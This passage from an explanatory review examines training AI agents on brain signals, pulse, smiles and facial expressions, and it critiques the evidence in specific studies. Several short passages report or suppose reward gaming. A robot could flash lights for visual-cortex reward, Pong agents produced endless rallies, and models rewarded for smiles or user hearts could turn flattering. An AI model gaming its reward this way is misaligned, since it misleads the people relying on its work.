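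If each brain recording were replaced with a random string of numbers, a large enough network could memorise the label for each string and give the right answers whenever it met those strings again. The arm would still improve, and flipping the answers would still undo the improvement, even though the strings contained no information about brain activity. The real decoder was small and probably did not memorise everything, but the noise test would give the same result whether or not it had.

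One result is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion. Flipping half of the answers makes a binary decoder no better than chance. At that level of noise, the arm trained on watchers' recordings did about as well as it did with a three-level decoder, which still beat the baseline in most conditions. Some of the gain therefore seems not to depend on correct answers. The formula changes the size of every Q-value target regardless of the decoder's output, and that alone could affect how the arm learns.

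Several controls would separate these explanations, and the study reports none of them:

- **Shuffled recordings.** The researchers could pair each action with a brain recording from a different moment, retrain the decoder and train the arm again. If the arm improved just as much, the match between brain and behaviour would not be the cause. Shifting each recording by a minute or two would do this while preserving its slow drift.
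- **A decoder without brain data.** This decoder would receive only something like the time since the attempt began. An agent that starts well and fails later is more likely to be failing as time passes, so a clock might predict the labels quite well.
- **New people.** The decoder would label only recordings from people outside its training data. For watching the robot, the earlier paper's score in this situation was 0.54, so I would expect most of the benefit to disappear.

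Even a decoder that passed all three tests would teach the arm only what it could already learn from ten near-optimal policies. As Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge, their labels measure how optimal an action was, not what the participant thought of it. If viewers rated each attempt afterwards, their ratings could differ from the labels based on the policies, and those differences are the main reason to consult a person.

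### Live feedback from a scanner

In *Towards generative AI-based fMRI paradigms*, Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on live brain responses to its actions. The agent was much simpler than the arm in the July study, which never received a reaction to its own behaviour. Ten people looked at a flickering checkerboard in an fMRI scanner while a learning algorithm chose the checkerboard's contrast and flicker rate. The algorithm's reward was the strength of the response in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see.

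Each pattern appeared for 5 seconds, followed by 11 seconds of rest, so the delayed blood-flow response had time to develop before the next choice. This makes it easy to tell which action caused each response, but 35 choices take more than nine minutes, and pausing for 11 seconds after every movement would be impractical for a robot.

By the 35th trial, the algorithm preferred the highest contrast in all 20 runs, two for each person. It was much less consistent about flicker. Gallitto and colleagues report an average preference of 18 flickers per second, give or take 10, but the algorithm settled on the highest rate in 11 runs and the lowest in 8, so the average represents almost none of them. For five of the ten people, the two runs ended at opposite extremes. The preference for high contrast is fairly easy to learn because contrast has a strong effect on the visual cortex. The flicker results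 suggest that 35 noisy trials are too few for learning anything subtler.

The response the algorithm maximised doesn't show whether people liked the pattern. The primary visual cortex responds strongly to high contrast, whether in a beautiful photograph, a warning sign or an irritating flicker. A household robot given the same reward could get more of it by flashing its lights than by doing the dishes. Gallitto and colleagues aimed to find out which stimuli activate a chosen brain region, and they don't claim to measure enjoyment. They hope eventually to use generated text, video or music to relieve pain or anxiety.

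That would require a different reward. One option is a whole-brain pattern such as Chang and colleagues' reward signature, which responds to winning money but apparently also to some disturbing pictures. An algorithm searching for ways to raise that score might find those pictures first.

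## Reward models that predict a bodily response

Learning from live brain responses requires someone to wear a headband or lie in a scanner throughout training. Another design needs people only at the start. Researchers record a group of people driving a car, for example, and train a neural network to predict their bodily responses from the view of the road. The agent then practises with nobody watching, and the network's prediction for each scene becomes part of its reward:

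scene → predicted pulse, smile or brain response → reward

### What the design gains and gives up

The main advantage of predicting responses, instead of recording them at every step, is scale. Recording new EEG for every step of training Kim and colleagues' simulated arm would have taken 83 hours. The network in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, a driving study from March 2026, can score the same number of steps in about 12 minutes. Delay also matters less, because researchers can match each response to the scene that caused it before they train the network. Predicted responses also don't fade with repetition the way a viewer's smiles do.

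But the agent loses a person who could correct it. People change their standards as an agent improves, as they did when training MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dogs, but a reward that depends only on the scene can't adjust in this way. The agent may also misbehave in a new way and create scenes that nobody in the recordings encountered. A live viewer would probably wince at these scenes, while the network has to extrapolate from the recordings.

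Research on explicit feedback suggests that this loss can be serious. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on comparisons between short clips of an agent. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent later reached situations that the comparisons didn't cover. The model had captured only part of the true reward, and maximising it could lead to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, for example, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies were extremely long.

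*PrefO2O* (2026) describes a similar problem in robots that reuse preferences from old tasks to learn new ones. The reused labels became unreliable when the new task depended on something the old ones rarely involved, such as stacking objects precisely. The method gives less weight to comparisons that are unlike its earlier data. A model of bodily responses could also give less weight to unfamiliar scenes, but recognising that a scene is unfamiliar doesn't show how a person would react to it.

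### A reward from the driver's pulse

In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) built a reward from the pulse in a driver's finger. Four licensed drivers each drove a simulated car through a maze of walls and ramps for about 20 minutes. When a person is startled or afraid, the body diverts blood away from the skin, and the pulse wave in the finger shrinks. In one recording, the wave began to shrink before the driver hit a wall, so a reward based on it could warn of a crash.

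A network learned to predict the height of the pulse wave, on a scale from 0 to 1, from images of the view ahead. Low predictions tended to go with tight spaces and nearby walls. McDuff and Kapoor combined the prediction with the task's own reward:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse

Suppose λ is 0.25 and the car earns a task reward of 0.8 for its speed. On an open stretch with a predicted pulse of 0.9, the total reward is 0.2 + 0.675 = 0.875. Beside a wall, with a predicted pulse of 0.3, the total reward for the same speed is 0.2 + 0.225 = 0.425.

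The researchers tested three tasks: driving fast, getting far from the starting point and reaching a goal. A collision subtracted 10 points and ended the attempt. In all three tasks, cars trained on a suitable mixture of rewards learned faster and drove for longer before crashing than cars trained on the task's reward alone. These results are averages over ten training runs. A λ of about 0.25 worked well, but at very low values the car stayed safe by hardly moving.

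McDuff and Kapoor also tried reducing the pulse's share of the reward over time, to 1/N in attempt N, or a tenth by the tenth attempt. In the speed task, these cars went longer without crashing than cars with a constant λ of 0.25. The researchers think they did so because they learned to avoid crashes first.

The pulse signal reflects arousal, not valence, as McDuff and Kapoor acknowledge. Their formula treats all arousal as bad, which makes sense in a maze where most arousal comes from nearly hitting walls, but excitement may be welcome in a racing game. *Play with Emotion* (Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022) rewarded agents for matching human players' arousal, and *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* (2024) used a model of players' arousal to train an agent that designs racetracks. Both used arousal ratings instead of bodily recordings.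 With either kind of data, a programmer has to decide whether arousal should count for or against the agent.

### Did the pulse add more than distance?

The main results used a network trained on one driver, whose pulse was the hardest of the four to predict. The network's typical error was 0.19, compared with 0.34 for random guesses. But if those guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 would have given an error of √(0.34² − 1/12), or about 0.18, slightly lower than the network's. The network may therefore have been more useful for detecting walls than for predicting this driver's pulse.

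McDuff and Kapoor considered this possibility and ran an important control. They replaced the predicted pulse with a hand-written reward for staying away from walls:

distance reward = 1 − e^(−distance to wall)

They tested it only on the speed task, where the car with the predicted pulse earned more and drove for longer between crashes. This is evidence that the recordings helped, but the hand-written reward was a weak baseline. If the distance is in metres, the reward is 0.63 at one metre, 0.95 at three and 0.99 at five, so it hardly changes until the car is very close to the wall. A gentler curve, or a formula that included speed, might have done better. The researchers suggest that the network had learned about context, such as the danger of turning at high speed, but the network seems to have received still images, which don't show speed directly.

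Another useful control would be to give the car the same reward at every step. This reward would contain no information about people or walls, but the car could still learn from it to avoid crashes, because a crash ends the attempt and the car receives no more reward.

### Smiles and exploration

In *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) used smiles to get a car to explore. Five people, told only to explore, drove around a simulated maze for an average of 11 minutes each. Software measured their smiles from webcam video, and a network learned to predict the smiles from the view ahead.

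The researchers did not train the car by RL in the main experiment. They first trained a policy to imitate a human driver, then used the predicted smiles to adjust its choice among five steering angles:

score = probability under the imitation policy + 6 × predicted smile

Suppose the imitation policy gives driving straight a probability of 0.5 and turning left a probability of 0.3. The predicted smile is 0.05 for the view straight ahead and 0.10 for the view to the left. Driving straight then scores 0.8 and turning left scores 0.9, so the car turns left.

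Each policy drove for 2,000 seconds and restarted at a random point after every collision. The table also includes a version that used the earlier study's pulse reward instead of smiles.

| Policy | Seconds per run | Area per run (m²) | Area per second (m²) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | 7.6 | 108 | 14.2 | 230 |
| Straight ahead | 8.3 | 115 | 13.9 | 206 |
| Imitation | 52.9 | 727 | 13.8 | 38 |
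| Imitation and pulse | 87.6 | 953 | 10.9 | 23 |
| Imitation and smiles | 79.8 | 1,059 | 13.3 | 27 |

The smile reward increased the area covered per run by 46% because the car took longer to crash. Zadok and colleagues attribute the increase to curiosity driven by positive feelings, but the car covered slightly less new ground per second than with imitation alone. The drop from 38 collisions to 27 could also be luck, since the difference has a standard error of about 8 if crashes happen independently.

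The researchers then tested whether the images from these drives were useful for computer vision. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct the images, then adapted it to estimate depth, label parts of a scene and turn sketches into images. Errors generally fell faster with images from the smile-guided car. To reach one level of accuracy at labelling scenes, the network needed images from about half as many smile-guided runs as imitation-policy runs, but the smile-guided runs were 51% longer, so it needed about three-quarters as much driving time.

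It's not clear why predicted smiles should help a car avoid walls. Drivers may have smiled more on open stretches, in which case a simple reward for the free space in each direction might work just as well. Smiles may also have been a stand-in for novelty, which could be tested with a bonus for visiting new places. The study tried neither of these rewards. Its comparison with the pulse reward doesn't answer the question, because that reward may also have depended on open space.

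Smiles could also be a dangerous reward in other driving situations, because a network trained on them could reward a car for frightening its passengers. Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, put 32 people in a simulator and analysed the faces of 24 of them as the car braked hard for a pedestrian. Fifteen showed no detectable reaction. The software classified the expressions of eight of the other nine as happy.

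### Predicting a driver's EEG

The March 2026 driving study is closer to current methods and uses brain recordings. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues recruited 32 people to drive in a virtual-reality simulator while wearing 64 electrodes. They excluded 12 of them because of motion sickness or too little engagement with the task, and analysed data from the other 20. In one scenario, drivers followed a car that braked without warning, and in the other they had to turn left through traffic that would not give way.

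The researchers looked for a positive EEG peak called the P3, which appears about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event. It also tends to grow with mental effort, and it was larger when people had to brake than when software braked for them. The P3 therefore doesn't measure valence. The drivers here were also reacting to the car in front, not judging an agent's driving.

A network used a short sequence of images, with objects such as cars and roads already labelled, to predict whether the response would be strong or weak. The training examples were divided evenly between the two classes, and the network was right 82% of the time. In recordings held out from training, the average P3 was much larger for scenes where the network predicted a strong response. However, Zhuang and colleagues split the data at random instead of by person, so this accuracy may not apply to new drivers.

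The agent's reward had four parts:

reward = −p + collision penalty + idling penalty + δ × gap reward

Here p is the predicted probability of a strong response, so the EEG part subtracts at most 1 per step, while a collision subtracts 100. The gap reward, weighted by δ, encourages the agent to stay between one and two seconds behind the next car.

The researchers trained five agents with each method and tested them in a different simulated town. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions.

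| Training method | Braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| RL without the EEG reward | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Imitation of human drivers | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| RL with human guidance | 44 ± 29 | 31 ± 30 |
| RL with a limit on collisions | 35 ± 34 | 32 ± 22 |
| RL with human preferences | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| RL with predicted EEG | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The standard errors here assume that the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across the five agents. In the braking scenario, the improvement over ordinary RL is 63 points, with a standard error of about 16, which is fairly strong evidence that the extra reward helped. The 13-point lead over human preferences has a standard error of about 22, so it could easily be chance. In the left-turn scenario, the gain over ordinary RL is 12 points, with a standard error of about 10, which is inconclusive.

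The reported spreads need checking. In the braking scenario, agents with the EEG reward completed 85% of the route on average, with a spread of 43. Five scores between 0 and 100 that average 85 cannot have a standard deviation above about 40, so the 43 is either a mistake or a different measure of spread.

Zhuang and colleagues argue that their method is more efficient than asking people for preferences. Three people took about 10 hours to make 2,000 comparisons. But the 20 drivers in the braking scenario each completed four six-minute sessions, for a total of eight hours, not counting the time to fit the electrodes or the 12 people whose data went unused. The network is also specific to its scenario, so other kinds of driving would require new recordings. The method would save much more time if one set of recordings could train many agents in many situations.

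### Human feeling or a warning of danger

Once the network is trained, its reward depends only on the scene and uses no new information about a person. The recordings are therefore useful only if the network learns from them something about scenes that a programmer would have missed or found hard to write down.

In the 2026 study, the gap reward already discouraged the agent from getting too close to the car ahead, but it ignored that car's speed. Suppose the agent drives at 8 metres per second, 12 metres behind a car that suddenly slows to 2 metres per second. The gap is still 12 / 8 = 1.5 seconds, which earns a positive reward, although the cars will collide in 12 / (8 − 2) = 2 seconds if neither changes speed. A network trained on scenes of sudden braking might detect this danger, but a hand-written penalty for a short time to collision would also detect it, without EEG.

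Zhuang and colleagues did not test a penalty based on time to collision in place of the EEG reward. They had the data to do so, because they trained the agent's policy network to predict time to collision as an extra output. Without this control, the study is good evidence that a dense warning signal can improve driving, but not that the signal has to come from brain activity.

*Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a "fear" signal can help train a driving agent without recordings of people. Software predicts how nearby cars will move and calculates the signal from the risks. The agent succeeded more often and finished faster than agents using the other methods in the study. Rong and colleagues did not compare the signal with a reward trained on data from real drivers, so their results don't show which is better.

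Bodily signals may also add little when a model already has information about the car. Van Elburg and colleagues asked passengers to rate their comfort from 0 to 10 by turning a knob. A network that predicted these ratings from the car's acceleration had an average error of 1.33 points. Adding skin conductance left the error almost unchanged, at 1.35. But every passenger experienced the same few recorded drives, so the test data closely resembled the training data. This probably made acceleration look more useful than it would be on a new road.

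The same experiment also gives a reason to keep people involved. When the car drove aggressively, comfort dropped twice as much if a pedestrian was crossing ahead, even though the car approached and stopped in exactly the same way with or without one. Passengers seemed to care about what would happen if the car failed to stop. A simple distance penalty would miss this concern because it would treat a child and a cardboard box alike.

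Researchers could use this difference to test what human recordings contribute. They would train one agent on predicted human responses and another on a carefully tuned time-to-collision penalty, then put people and harmless objects at the same distances from the road. If the recordings captured human concern, the agent trained on them should leave more room around people than around objects.

### More general predictors

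A network that could predict responses to any scene would make new recordings in each situation unnecessary. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes TRIBE v2, which predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and text. Its predictions were better than chance across most of the cortex, but their correlations with the real recordings were about a third to a half as strong in deeper regions, including the ventral striatum, which is important for reward.

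Accurate predictions of brain activity also aren't necessarily useful. In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) applied an earlier version of the model to 48 YouTube videos to test whether it predicted a stronger brain response at moments that viewers often replayed. After controlling for each moment's position in the video, the correlation was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero and about the same as the correlation between replays and the loudness of the soundtrack.

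A more complex model trained on the predicted brain activity had a much higher correlation, 0.47, but so did a control that used only the average replay pattern of other videos. Sahu and Pandey suspect that training on many people removes the individual variation that makes real brain recordings informative. Replays are not the same as approval, though, and the model they used to predict brain activity covered only the cortex.

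*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training a reward model to predict brain signals and explicit ratings together. The ratings would tie the reward more closely to what people thought. Researchers could also train a second model on the ratings alone to find out whether the brain signals added anything.

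## Facial and brain feedback for language and image models

People's reactions to the content of a text or picture can be hard to separate from their opinion of how well the model did its job. A passenger who winces in a self-driving car is probably reacting to how it is driving, but a reader who winces at a story may be reacting to what happens in it. A good account of a tragedy should not make readers smile, so a language model rewarded for smiles could learn to replace tragic events with happy ones.

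### Frowning at a sentence

A research group at Utrecht University has measured how the frown muscle responds to individual words in a story. *Corrugator activity reflects integrated simulation and multifaceted evaluation when processing affective language* (Kloostra, Beulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's earlier experiments. People read about a character who had behaved well or badly, then learned that the character was happy or angry. If the character had behaved well, readers frowned more at "angry" than at "happy". If the character had behaved badly, they frowned about equally at both words.

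The group's explanation is that readers imagine Mark's emotion and also judge whether he deserves it, and that both processes move the muscle at once. The group explored this idea in *Emotion in Stories* and *Tracking Affective Language Comprehension*. The made-up numbers below illustrate it, with positive numbers meaning more frowning.

| Sentence | Imagining the emotion | Judging whether it is fair | Total |
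|---|---|---|---|
| Good Mark is happy | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Good Mark is angry | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Bad Mark is happy | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Bad Mark is angry | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Kloostra and colleagues acknowledge that two opposing effects cancelling out is not the simplest explanation for a missing difference. But if they are right, a frown at a sentence mixes two reactions to its content before the reader has formed any opinion of the writing. A language model rewarded for relaxed brows would earn the most reward by writing about likeable people enjoying themselves.

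One way to reduce the problem is to show a reader two accounts of the same event. She should react similarly to the event itself in both cases, so a difference in her reactions would more likely be due to the writing.

### Smiling at sketches

Sketches of everyday things are an easier case, because a drawing of a crab rarely upsets anyone. Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used viewers' faces to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that turns a list of 128 numbers into pen strokes. They did this in four steps:

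1. Sketch RNN drew 334 sketches from random lists of numbers.
2. A web app showed the sketches to 28 people and filmed them with their own webcams. Software measured how amused, contented, sad or focused they looked, compared with their own average expression.
3. One network learned to predict these expressions from the 128 numbers behind each sketch.
4. A second network learned to adjust random lists so that the predicted expressions became more positive. Sketch RNN then drew from the adjusted lists.

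The researchers had first checked how facial expressions related to ratings of quality in a pilot study with 7 people and 30 sketches. Ratings rose with contentment (r = 0.58) and amusement (r = 0.55). They fell with sadness (r = −0.41) and with concentration (r = −0.58), which the software recognised partly from frowning.

The improved model drew larger, smiling cats with whiskers, and more recognizable rhinoceroses. In a test with 76 new viewers, its sketches produced more amusement and less sadness than the original model's, though both differences were only just statistically significant. In a more important test, 79 people chose which of two sketches they preferred. They chose the improved model's sketches 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times, or 62% to 38%.

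This is good evidence that the sketches improved, because the final test used people's stated preferences rather than their smiles. It is weaker evidence about how much the facial expressions contributed. The original model often drew scribbles, so almost any signal that steered it away from them would have helped. Jaques and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original, not with one trained on shuffled expressions or on a few hundred clicks.

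The viewers also smiled for other reasons, such as the idea of an AI drawing pictures or the sight of their own face on the screen, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. They looked sadder as they saw more sketches. Averaging over many viewers reduces the random noise, but a smiling cat may still get more smiles than an equally well-drawn grumpy one. This bias hardly matters for drawings of cats, but it would matter for portraits of people who should look sad, such as a grieving widow.

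### Dividing one rating among many replies

Rating a conversation creates a credit assignment problem that rating a single sketch does not. If someone talks to a language model for half an hour and then gives one rating, training the model requires working out which replies led to that rating. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses listeners' facial expressions to help divide the rating among the replies. The method is called GELI, for "global explicit" and "local implicit" feedback.

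The data came from 1,656 video calls between pairs of people, lasting 31 minutes on average. Afterwards, participants reported how positive or negative they had felt during the call. A reward model reads the transcript and gives each remark a score, r. Training reduces the following loss:

loss = λ × (rating − sum of all r)² + (1 − λ) × average of (f − r)²

The first term pushes the scores to add up to the rating. In the second term, f is 1 if the listener's face looked positive and 0 otherwise, so remarks that pleased the listener should score higher. The setting λ controls the balance between the two.

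Suppose a call has three remarks and a rating of 2, and the listener looks pleased after the first and third. Scores of 1, 0 and 1 make both terms zero. Scores of 0, 2 and 0 also add up to 2, so we couldn't rule them out from the rating alone. But their second term is (1 + 4 + 1) / 3 = 2.

The finished reward model takes only text as input. Lee and colleagues used it to train Llama 2, a language model released in 2023, with ordinary RLHF. The listeners' facial reactions all came from conversations with other people, not with Llama 2.

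Reward models trained only on facial affect were much worse at reproducing the ratings. Their mean squared error was 1,546, compared with 172 for the best model trained on ratings alone and 177 for one trained on both. Always guessing the average rating would have given 245. However, the face-only model was at a disadvantage in this test because it had never learned the scale of the ratings, and a sum of many scores near 0 or 1 may not match that scale.

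Lee and colleagues therefore also had 300 online workers judge the trained language models' replies. The table shows how often replies met five of the eight criteria.

| Source of the reply | Emotional connection | Positivity | Interesting | Would use again | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 31% | 27% | 24% | 28% | 80% |
| Trained on ratings alone | 21% | 16% | 18% | 11% | 69% |
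| Trained on faces alone | 23% | 25% | 19% | 26% | 90% |
| Trained on both (GELI) | 40% | 44% | 38% | 42% | 81% |
| The person in the call | 16% | 16% | 17% | 17% | 85% |

Training on facial expressions alone made Llama 2 worse on five of the eight criteria, although the paper's text reports only three. On a second set of conversations, written by an AI, it was worse on all eight. Training on both signals improved most scores on both sets.

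The combination may work because facial reactions help identify the good remarks, which a rating of the whole conversation does not do. The rating, in turn, may limit the effect of a reaction to a passing joke. But any signal that varied from remark to remark might have helped. Lee and colleagues did not try combining the rating with shuffled faces, or with the sentiment of the words, which needs no camera. They also trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

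The rating measures how pleasant a call felt, which may differ from how good the other person's replies were. In one sample, a man says he now sees his psychiatrist by phone and going in person seems unnecessary. The original Llama 2 agrees but mentions some downsides, while the GELI model twice calls the arrangement "really great". The GELI model's reply is more pleasant but might be less useful to him.

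The workers rated real people's replies below the untrained model's on most criteria, probably because transcribed speech is full of remarks like "uh huh". High scores may therefore partly reflect how fluent and warm a reply sounds.

### What is left for the face to do

In *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), the successor to GELI, OpenAI's o3-mini receives the whole transcript and the final rating, and splits the rating among the speaker's remarks. One version of the method uses only the words, while the other adds written descriptions of the listener's behaviour. Nine of the second version's 17 features come from facial expressions: a smile detector and scores for eight categories, such as happiness and contempt. The rest cover the voice, gaze, nods and words.

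The face is therefore one cue among many, and the language model's training doesn't use it directly, because the final reward model again takes only text as input. On calls from the original dataset, the version with behavioural cues and the words-only version did about equally well, with judges saying they would talk to them again in 21% and 20% of cases, respectively. The cues made more difference on the AI-written conversations, where the words-only version was no better than the untrained model on most social criteria. No version removed the face but kept the voice and gaze, so the results don't show how much the face contributed.

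For example, when a speaker asks, "have you finished college?", the words-only version treats the question as neutral or slightly positive, since it sounds like friendly interest. The version with cues gives it a negative score, perhaps because the listener looked or sounded uncomfortable, which a transcript alone can't show.

The method did less well when the topic was distressing. In conversations with people seeking emotional support, the version with cues raised the share of replies judged positive from 17% to 36%. But the share judged sensible fell from 92% to 77%, and the share judged specific from 89% to 76%. Those qualities may matter more than positivity to someone whose father has just died. The words-only version showed a similar pattern.

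Facial expressions can also be given to a model as input instead of being used as a reward. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) adds to a language model's prompt either a description of a simulated student's expression or the video frame in which the expression is strongest. This made the tutor's replies more responsive to the student's expressions without retraining. A tutor can respond to a frown by asking what is confusing, but rewarding it for removing frowns might just teach it to set easier problems.

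### Preferences from people reading film reviews

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, tried to decode readers' preferences from existing EEG recordings of 12 people reading 400 sentences from film reviews. An eye tracker had recorded which word each person was looking at, so the researchers could match the EEG to individual words.

The researchers paired each positive sentence with neutral and negative ones, and counted the positive sentence as preferred. A decoder based on Llama 3 scored each sentence from its words and the EEG. They trained it with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula, which raises the preferred sentence's score relative to the other's, and tested it on sentences it had not seen. The table shows how often the decoder chose the positive sentence with each of two versions of Llama 3.

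| Input | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The base decoder beat guessing by 29.3 percentage points using text alone, and adding EEG data increased that margin by 3.6 points. The text alone therefore gave the decoder about nine-tenths of its advantage over guessing.

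The comparison with noise makes the EEG look more useful than this. The gap is 7.5 points, but more than half of it arose because adding hundreds of meaningless numbers per word made the decoder less accurate. The comparison does suggest that the EEG features contained useful information, though not necessarily about the reader's feelings, because the features also depended on when and for how long she looked at each word. Eye movements alone, or EEG recorded during other sentences, would have been better controls.

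EEG might also add less to a stronger language model. The words of a film review usually make clear whether it is positive, and 79% is not a high score for text alone.

Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's choices to train GPT-2, a much older language model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Unlike RLHF, DPO needs no reward model or RL, and adjusts the language model directly on pairs of texts. For each pair, the loss is:

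loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

π is the probability the model now gives a text, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The setting β affects how far the model moves from its starting point. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5, and training doubles the probability of the chosen text and halves that of the rejected text. The term in brackets is then ln 2 − ln 0.5 = 1.39, and the loss falls to −ln σ(0.69) = 0.41. DPO treats every pair as a preference, so it trains the model to favor the wrong text if the decoder picks it.

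The trained model wrote more positive reviews than the original. Training on EEG-based choices worked about as well as training on human ratings of the same 506 sentence pairs, or slightly better. It also worked about as well as training on choices from the text-only decoder, so the brain recordings made little difference to the final model.

Positive sentiment is also a poor substitute for preference. The readers were judging whether each sentence was positive, not which sentences they liked. A reader may enjoy witty criticism of a bad film more than bland praise for a good one. The trained model produced positive continuations even for hostile openings. Given the start of a sentence asking whether anyone needs a 77-minute film to explain something, it produced "Absolutely!" followed by praise for the film. This counts as a success in the experiment, even though the reviewer's joke is lost.

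### Reading answers and listening to them

In *Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs*, Park, Mansour and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring approval. Thirty people read 50 AI-written answers for 12 seconds each and rated how satisfied they were. A network given only their EEG distinguished "very satisfied" from "very dissatisfied" with 81% accuracy.

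The researchers chose answers that an earlier group found clearly good or clearly bad, and they excluded the milder ratings, leaving 796 of the 1,500 trials. Each person's trials appeared in both the training and the test data. Everyone also read the same answers, so the network may have partly learned how people's eyes move across particular texts. Park and colleagues describe the result as a demonstration of feasibility, not an estimate of accuracy in real use.

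Reactions to speech are harder to decode, because a conversation has no fixed moment at which to look for them. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) trained decoders on two people who watched a cursor move towards or away from a target. These decoders were right 67% and 64% of the time. The two people then listened to an AI complete sentences with expected or unexpected words. The decoders' output fluctuated throughout, with no clear response to those words.

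Even a clear response would have been ambiguous, because an unexpected ending can be a good one. One of the sentences with an unexpected ending, "While eating the soup, Ariel could taste the mold," might be a good first line for a horror story. Penalising a model for every unexpected word would also keep it from learning to tell jokes, which rely on surprise.

### An image generator that redraws when the viewer is dissatisfied

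Brain signals can also guide a model without training it. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses EEG to decide whether an image needs another attempt. A decoder estimates from the viewer's EEG the probability that she is satisfied with the image. If it is at least 50%, the system keeps the image. Otherwise, an AI model compares the image with the original request, rewrites the prompt and has the image generator try again, up to five times.

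To train the decoder, the researchers recorded EEG from ten healthy people, each of whom judged 130 images. Participants pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" and then immediately judged the same image again. The researchers dropped trials in which the two answers differed. The best decoder, which was pretrained on a large collection of other EEG recordings, classified 80.7% of the remaining trials correctly.

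Dropping the inconsistent trials gives cleaner labels, but it also removes the images people were unsure about. A working system would have to deal with those too, so its accuracy would probably be lower.

The decoder used the EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press, so it may have detected the viewer preparing to move a finger. Two results make this less likely. Accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before the press, and removing the electrodes over the brain's movement areas reduced accuracy the least.

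The system seemed to produce much better images. Five people judged the results, and the share they found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 28% for Stable Diffusion XL, a weaker generator. But Zhang and colleagues compared the final images only with the first ones, not with images revised without EEG, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the brain signal.

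If rewriting the prompt had no effect, every new GPT-4o image would have the same 65% chance of satisfying the viewer. Keeping the first image accepted by a decoder that is right 80% of the time would still raise the success rate to about 88%. In that case, nearly all of the improvement would come from the EEG. For Stable Diffusion XL, the same calculation gives only 10%, so better prompts probably account for much of its rise to 28%.

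But some requests fail repeatedly, such as one for exactly seven ice cubes and three coins. Redrawing would then help less than the calculation suggests, and success would depend more on rewriting the prompt. The AI model that rewrites the prompt could also check whether the image matches the request. Comparing its decisions with the decoder's would show whether a viewer's EEG adds anything.

### Clicks, comments and AI judges

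For most people, a click provides more information than an EEG reading and costs far less. If viewers are satisfied half the time, a reading that is right 80.7% of the time carries:

1 + 0.807 log₂ 0.807 + 0.193 log₂ 0.193 ≈ 0.29 bits

A click that always matches the viewer's opinion carries one bit, as much as three or four such readings. Clicks are also much easier to collect in bulk. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model for Meta's chatbot on a million replies, some of which users had marked with a heart. Zhang and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour and a half each, and at their pace, judging a million replies would take more than 11,000 hours.

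EEG could provide a reading for every reply, whereas users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The lack of a heart is therefore very weak evidence of what a user thought of a reply. Users also tend to give hearts to warm, encouraging replies, and models trained to please users have their own problems.

Comments can also explain what is wrong. In one example from *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a user asks the model to label the y-axis of a plot. No current EEG decoder could infer that request from the user's dissatisfaction. Such messages cost nothing extra to collect, but the paper reports that simple training on them can make a model worse.

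If the feedback has to be effortless, gaze and mouse movements may be more practical than EEG because users need no special equipment. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded both from 59 online workers as they read answers to 1,336 questions, tracking their gaze with their own webcams. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% with text alone to 64%, though the text-only model was barely better than guessing, which left plenty of room for improvement.

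An AI judge is even cheaper and can give reasons, but its judgements may differ from people's. Harada and Oseki cite three experiments in which people disagreed with AI judgements up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. A judge that sees only the text also can't detect whether a particular reader already knows the answer or finds a joke tiresome.

Bodily signals are most likely to help where a person's opinion differs from what an AI judge would predict. To test this, researchers could have people rate answers, then check whether adding their EEG or facial expressions helps a strong AI judge predict those ratings. Harada and Oseki made a similar comparison, but their labels described the sentences' sentiment instead of the readers' opinions.

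### People who cannot speak or type

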